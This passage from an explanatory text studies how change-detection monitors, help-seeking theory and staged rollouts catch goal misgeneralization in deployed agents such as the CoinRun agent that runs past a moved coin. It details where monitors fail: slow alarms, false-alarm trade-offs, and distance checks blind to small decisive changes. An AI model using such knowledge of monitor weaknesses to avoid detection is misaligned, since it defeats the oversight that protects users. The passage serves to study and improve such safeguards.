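In CoinRun, an agent that has passed the coin can often turn back until time runs out, so even the late requests for help that Trinh and colleagues observed at the far wall left some chance of success. But if an agent deletes a customer's records before asking for help, the loss may be permanent.

### Counting failures before the alarm

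Suppose the coin moves away from the right-hand end in 90% of episodes, as in the earlier calculation, and the agent misses it every time it moves. The average number of failures up to the alarm is then 0.9 times the average delay. The monitor that checks the coin raises the alarm after an average of 2.35 episodes, or about two failures. The monitor with the noisy score takes about 605 episodes, or about 545 failures. With no shift, both monitors run for an average of about 10,000 episodes before a false alarm.

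If the first monitor reads the coin's position at the start of a level and the response is immediate, the response can prevent a failure in the episode that triggers the alarm. That still leaves about one failure, and the monitor can rarely do better, because it needs two sightings in a row to raise the alarm and the agent has already failed by the second.

For missed coins, this count is a reasonable measure of harm, since the second costs as much as the first. Sometimes the harm compounds, as when one failed component overloads the next. Halme and Koivunen describe a penalty for such cases, proposed by H. Vincent Poor:

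cost of a delay of d observations = (β^d − 1)/(β − 1), with β greater than 1.

With β = 1.1, the penalty is 16 for a delay of 10 observations and 57 for a delay of 20. The best monitor for the worst-case average of this penalty is a CUSUM that also adds log β to its running total at every observation.

### When one failure is too many

If a single failure is irreversible, the probability of an alarm before that failure matters more than the average delay. Suppose the agent will do irreparable damage in the third episode after a change. One monitor always raises its alarm in the fifth episode. Another raises it in the first episode half the time and in the eleventh otherwise, so its average delay is six episodes. The second monitor prevents the damage half the time, while the first never does, despite its shorter average delay.

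*Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test* (Moustakides, 2014) shows that the Shewhart test is the best monitor under the tightest deadline, when an alarm counts only if it comes on the first observation after the change. The test, which dates from the early days of factory quality control, uses only the latest observation and raises an alarm if that observation's likelihood ratio is high enough. Adding up earlier evidence doesn't help, because in the worst case everything before the first changed observation looks ordinary.

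Suppose the monitor that checks the coin raises an alarm at a fraction r of its sightings, chosen at random. Its chance of catching the first changed episode is 0.9r, and its average run length is 1/(0.01r) episodes. Keeping the run length at 10,000 requires r = 0.01, which gives a 0.9% chance of catching the first episode. Raising an alarm at every sighting catches 90% of first episodes but produces a false alarm every 100 episodes on average. So a monitor that is close to ideal by its average delay is nearly useless against a fatal first failure, unless the operators accept 100 times as many false alarms. The noisy score does even worse. At a run length of 10,000, it has a 0.015% chance of raising an alarm in the first changed episode, compared with 0.010% in an ordinary one.

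This trade-off exists because 1% of ordinary episodes include a sighting. Without those episodes, the monitor could catch the first moved coin with no false alarms.

Deadlines of more than one observation call for something between the two kinds of rule. Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, find the best rule for a window of any fixed length, judged by the average chance of success. For a window of two observations, its score is

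ℓ(t) + ℓ(t)·ℓ(t−1),

where ℓ(t) is the likelihood ratio of the latest observation and ℓ(t−1) that of the one before. The first term is the evidence that the change has only just happened, and the second that it happened one observation ago. The score leaves out earlier starting points because an alarm for those would already be too late. The alarm threshold also varies with the latest observation, since strong evidence now is worth carrying into the next score.

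Tajer and Heydari simulated a shift of one standard deviation, with an average run length near 100 and a deadline of two observations. The table gives the lowest chance of a timely alarm across the five change times they tried.

| Rule | Chance of an alarm in time |
|---|---|
| Best rule for this deadline | 19.2% |
| Shewhart, latest observation only | 17.6% |
| CUSUM | 9.9% |

At the stricter false-alarm setting, CUSUM meets the deadline about half as often as a rule with no memory, although CUSUM has the smallest worst-case average delay. Even the best rule usually misses the deadline at this setting. When Tajer and Heydari allowed a false alarm every 20 observations, all three rules met the deadline between 43% and 46% of the time, so the choice of rule matters most when false alarms have to be rare.

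Longer deadlines make the problem easier. Tajer and Heydari prove that the chance of a timely alarm approaches 100% as false alarms become rare, provided the deadline stays some fixed percentage longer than log(γ)/KL(f1, f0), which is Lorden's formula for the delay. If the deadline is short and fixed, making false alarms rarer can instead drive that chance toward zero.

### How bad is bad enough?

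Holding every failure to the first-observation standard would flood the operators with alarms, so designers have to decide which failures deserve it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* offers a scale with two reference points. The baseline value V₀ is what people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value V₁ is what they can expect if events unfold without any relation to their preferences, as if the benefits of past human effort had gone. An agent's expected performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

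V ≤ η·V₁ + (1 − η)·V₀.

In the paper's small-grid example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance is catastrophic to degree 0.5 if it falls to 3.9 or below. A robot that knocks over a vase performs only slightly below the baseline.

By this standard, the CoinRun agent does no harm when it misses a coin, because without an agent nobody would have collected the coin either. The agent that followed the misleading partner did harm, since it scored far worse than if it had stood still. Counting failures is enough for the first agent, but the second needs an early alarm if the penalties represent serious harm.

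The scale is a limited guide to monitoring because it applies to the expected result of a design before deployment, so a monitor can't compute it from a single event. It also measures the size of a loss, not whether anyone can repair it. A long power cut may therefore rank as much worse than a broken vase, even if the power can be restored and the vase can't be repaired.

### Asking before acting

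Suppose each of the 50 daily conflicts in the earlier example could do irreparable damage, and a detector catches 90% of them in time. The chance of getting through one day without damage is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For a 99% chance, the detector could miss no more than about 1 conflict in 5,000.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) build a theory around this multiplication. At each of T steps, an agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the right action or at least a good one. The payoff of a step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, where catastrophe means any irreparable harm. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent never learns these probabilities, because in real life people find out only whether a disaster happened. The goal is for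 the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's as T grows, while the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero.

Without further restrictions, no agent can achieve both. The proof divides the range of possible inputs into many sections and picks the safe action in each at random, so the agent can't infer the safe action in one section from the mentor's answer in another. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most sections, and it guesses wrong about half the time. The small risks from these wrong guesses accumulate until catastrophe is nearly certain, even though the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

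The positive result needs several assumptions. The mentor follows a fixed policy that belongs to a known and sufficiently simple class. For some classes, the inputs must also not be too concentrated in any one place. The most important assumption is local generalization, which limits the risk of using advice from one situation in another:

| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

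Here m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and L is a constant. The left side is the effect, in situation x, of taking the mentor's action for x′ instead of m(x).

Under these assumptions, a fairly simple procedure works. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers it when the policy's action differs from the mentor's. At each step, it draws a policy according to these weights and checks whether the mentor took the policy's proposed action in an earlier situation close to the present one. If so, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the distance check limits how dangerous each one can be.

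The distance check is an out-of-distribution detector. The detectors in the experiments compare the present situation with everything in the training data, but the distance check compares it only with situations in which the mentor advised the action the agent is about to take.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward in a world without resets. In the paper's example, an agent chooses between two untried actions, one leading to permanent high reward and the other to permanent low reward. If it learns only by trial, it can't find out which is which without risking permanent low reward. Some older theories would still rate an agent that chose wrongly as a success, because once it is trapped, no action is better than any other. The new theory compares the agent's whole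 run with a separate run by the mentor from the same start, so a wrong first choice counts against the agent at every later step.

The guarantee is that both the average shortfall in reward per step and the share of steps with a request for help go to zero. They may do so extremely slowly. Apart from constants, the bound on the share of steps with a request is

T^(−1/(2n + 2)),

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With n = 1, this falls to 10% after 10,000 steps. With n = 10, it takes 10²² steps. These are upper limits, and an actual agent might ask less, but Plaut and colleagues themselves describe the rates as only barely better than constant asking when n is large. Their agent starts with no knowledge, and they expect that an initial set of data could reduce the number of requests considerably. They also say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use,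 partly because it needs the equivalent of a perfect out-of-distribution detector.

### When a small change is decisive

The moved coin is a hard case for local generalization. If the CoinRun agent has asked for help only in ordinary levels, where the mentor always went right, "go right" and "go to the coin" both fit all of the mentor's advice, and the weights can't separate them. In that case, the distance check determines whether the agent asks for help when the coin moves.

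In the simplified image from the earlier example, an unexpected coin raises 48 of 12,288 numbers by one standard deviation each. Adding the coin therefore moves the image a distance of √48, or about 7, while two unrelated ordinary images are about √(2 × 12,288), or 157, apart. A distance threshold low enough to flag the coin will also flag nearly every ordinary image as unfamiliar.

Suppose passing the coin meant certain disaster, so that using the wrong advice at a distance of 7 raises the probability of disaster from 0 to 1. Then L must be at least 1/7. Two ordinary images are 157 apart, so for them the assumption limits the risk to 157/7 at best, or about 22, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Local generalization still holds, but it guarantees nothing until the mentor has given advice on an almost identical image.

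Plaut and colleagues anticipate this objection in both papers. A situation can be described by something other than its raw pixels. In their example, 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray normally carry similar risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a suitable description would place the two spots far apart. The agent only needs a way to measure distances in the description, not the description itself.

That reply is correct, but the difficulty is then how to measure distance. If a CoinRun level were described by a single number, the coin's distance from the right-hand end, a moved coin would be very unfamiliar and n would be 1, the most favorable case for the guarantee. But the designers would choose that number only if they already suspected that the coin's position matters, and then they could write an alarm for it directly.

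The theory can't drop the assumption either. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that without local generalization, disaster is nearly certain for an agent that rarely asks its mentor for help, even if the mentor is very simple. In the proof, the mentor takes one action inside a narrow hidden interval and another action everywhere else, and a single mistake is fatal. The agent can't find the interval without asking almost everywhere. Goal misgeneralization has much the same structure when two goals conflict only rarely, in situations nobody thought to check.

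### What should the alarm trigger?

The simplest response is to pause the agent. This works well when a delay does no harm, as when the agent is drafting a document. A pause is dangerous when the agent has left something half done or is supporting a load. A surgical robot that freezes mid-cut leaves the patient at risk, and a program that stops halfway through moving a company's accounts to a new system may leave some payments in both systems and others in neither.

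False alarms make this worse because each one triggers the same response. In the earlier example, 45 of 2,044 daily alarms were correct, or about 1 in 45. If every alarm stops the agent, stopping is worthwhile only if a correct alarm prevents more than about 45 times the harm that one stop causes. This condition is easy to meet when a stop wastes a few seconds of computer time, but hard to meet when each stop could injure someone.

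A handover gives control to a person, whom Plaut and colleagues call a mentor. Their examples are a doctor who oversees AI surgeons and a backup driver in an autonomous car, and they assume the mentor is always available and answers instantly. Real people need time to work out what is happening. If a driver needs five seconds to take over at 30 meters per second, the car travels 150 meters in that time, so the alarm has to come at least that far ahead of the danger. The person also has to know the intended goal and notice that the agent is pursuing a different one, which may be difficult when the agent is driving smoothly toward the wrong place.

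A third option is to switch to a restricted policy that is known to be safe, such as slowing down and pulling over. Some theories of safe learning assume that the agent has such a policy from the start. That assumption is reasonable for failures the designers have studied, but riskier after a shift, because the fallback may rely on the same conditions as the main agent. A backup trained on the original CoinRun levels could also run past the coin. A simple rule with few actions is less likely to have learned a wrong goal, but it can still be wrong for the new setting.

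Operators can match their response to the strength of the alarm. A weak alarm can trigger a minor response, such as slowing the agent down or taking a second look, and only a strong or repeated one needs to stop the agent. Slowing down also gives both the monitor and the person more time to catch a problem before the agent commits to an action.

### Buying time with reversible actions and gradual deployment

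A slow monitor can still prevent the harm if operators can undo an action. Suppose each episode's results take effect only after four more episodes have finished, and an alarm cancels all results still waiting. The monitor that requires two sightings in a row then has five episodes to catch the change. It has a 98.7% chance of doing so, with the same average run length of about 10,000 episodes. Without the wait, its best chance of catching the change in the first episode at that run length was 0.9%.

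The delay doesn't make up for a poor monitor, since the noisy score would need a queue of many hundreds of episodes. When a single conflict arises among ordinary episodes, the delay gives a reviewer time to look at that case, but it doesn't give this monitor a second observation. Some actions, such as making an incision or sending a message, can't be held in a queue or can't be undone once released.

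Gradual deployment limits the damage done while people respond. Suppose the company's agents play 100,000 episodes a day, all the agents encounter the moved coin at the same moment, and one monitor receives all the episodes as a single stream. Staff need an hour to shut the agents down after the alarm. The table compares a full release with a release to 1% of users.

| Release | Monitor | Failures before the alarm | Failures during the response | Total, about |
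|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Checks the coin | 2 | 3,750 | 3,750 |
| Full | Noisy score | 545 | 3,750 | 4,300 |
| 1% | Checks the coin | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| 1% | Noisy score | 545 | 38 | 580 |

In the full release, the better monitor makes little difference, because most of the failures happen after the alarm. A faster shutdown would prevent many more failures than a better monitor would. In the small release, the better monitor prevents more than 90% of the failures. A given monitor needs the same amount of evidence in both releases, so the same number of failures happen before the alarm, but the small release spreads them over more time.

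Under the procedure for asking for help, the agent gains independence gradually. At first every situation is unfamiliar and the mentor makes most of the decisions. The agent takes over as situations begin to resemble earlier ones, rather than on a fixed schedule. A company could similarly widen a release only after reviewers have checked a set number of varied cases.

A small release helps only if it includes situations where the two goals conflict. If 1 episode in 2,000 contains such a conflict, a release with 1,000 episodes a day needs about six days for a 95% chance of including at least one, and the monitor still has to detect it. Some conflicts also take time to develop within a run. A trial of short games, for example, would not have exposed the agent that kept collecting shields.
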